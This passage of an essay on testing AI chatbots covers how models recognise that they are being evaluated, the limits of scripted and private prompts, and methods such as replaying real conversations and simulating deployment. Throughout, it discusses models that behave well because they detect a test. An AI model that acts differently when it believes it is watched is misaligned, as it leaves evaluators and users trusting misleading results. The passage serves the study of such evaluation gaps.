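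A long run of unusual messages may be better evidence of a test. The tester of the headphone shop's chatbot spent twenty minutes claiming that an assistant, an email and then a manager had promised her a refund. A real customer might make one of these claims but would be unlikely to make all three. Starting a fresh conversation for each variation would remove this clue, and the shop could give its invented customers plausible names and order histories. Another clue is an explicit mention of grading. One business task in the transcripts included a note that somebody would grade the final message, and two of three models treated the note as decisive evidence of a test.

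Test recognition does more harm to exploratory testing than to scripted testing. If a chatbot behaves well because it has recognised a test, a scripted tester gets one misleading score. An explorer may also conclude that the topic is safe and spend the rest of the session on other topics, so the false result affects the choice of later tests.

### What remains of the case for scripts

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that prewritten tests let people examine known risks and compare models under controlled conditions. With generative models, however, using the same prompts doesn't guarantee the same conditions. If a newer version of a model has trained on the prompts, or more often recognises them as tests, its score may rise for that reason alone. Repeating a script is very useful for testing ordinary software, but in this case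 it would precisely compare the versions' familiarity with the test instead of the behaviour it was meant to measure.

Keeping the tests private solves part of this problem. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, and suggests protecting published ones with passwords and marker text that lets developers filter them out of training data. Its example is its own GDPval, a set of work tasks written by professionals and graded by trained reviewers, but it acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources.

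A model may recognise a test even if the test has been kept private. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether GDPval transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use, and it chose the benchmark more than 89 per cent of the time. When they asked instead whether the aim was to get a practical task done or to measure performance, it chose measurement at most 5 per cent of the time. The tasks were evidently realistic, but the model could still usually tell that they came from a benchmark.

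Private prompts also wear out. Running them on a rented model sends them to its supplier, and a team that repairs every failure will gradually fit the chatbot to its own test. Replacing some of the prompts each time makes this visible. Suppose the shop keeps 200 old prompts and writes 100 new ones before an update:

| Version of the chatbot | Passes on old prompts | Passes on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
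| Before the update | 85% | 85% |
| After the update | 95% | 85% |

The first row suggests that the two sets are about equally hard. The second suggests that the update fixed the chatbot's responses to particular prompts but not the underlying weaknesses. The shop would have missed this if it had run only the old prompts. This method can't detect whether the chatbot recognises that it is being tested, because it may recognise both sets equally well.

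Building tests from real conversations is a better way to deal with models recognising tests. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement, which another model grades. This is still scripted testing, but users wrote the scripts without knowing they would become tests. GPT-5.2 labelled these conversations as tests about as rarely as it did actual conversations with users.

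In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared predictions from simulated deployment with what models did after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were correct in seven of 13. Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change was about as accurate overall as the simulation, partly because many rates hardly moved. The worst prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

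The shop could replay last month's chats before each update if it had its customers' permission and removed their personal details. The method generates only one reply per conversation, so it would show how the new version answers a customer who claims that an assistant promised a refund, but not what happens if the customer then insists. It also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Somebody still has to search for rarer failures and for weaknesses that no customer has yet tried to exploit.
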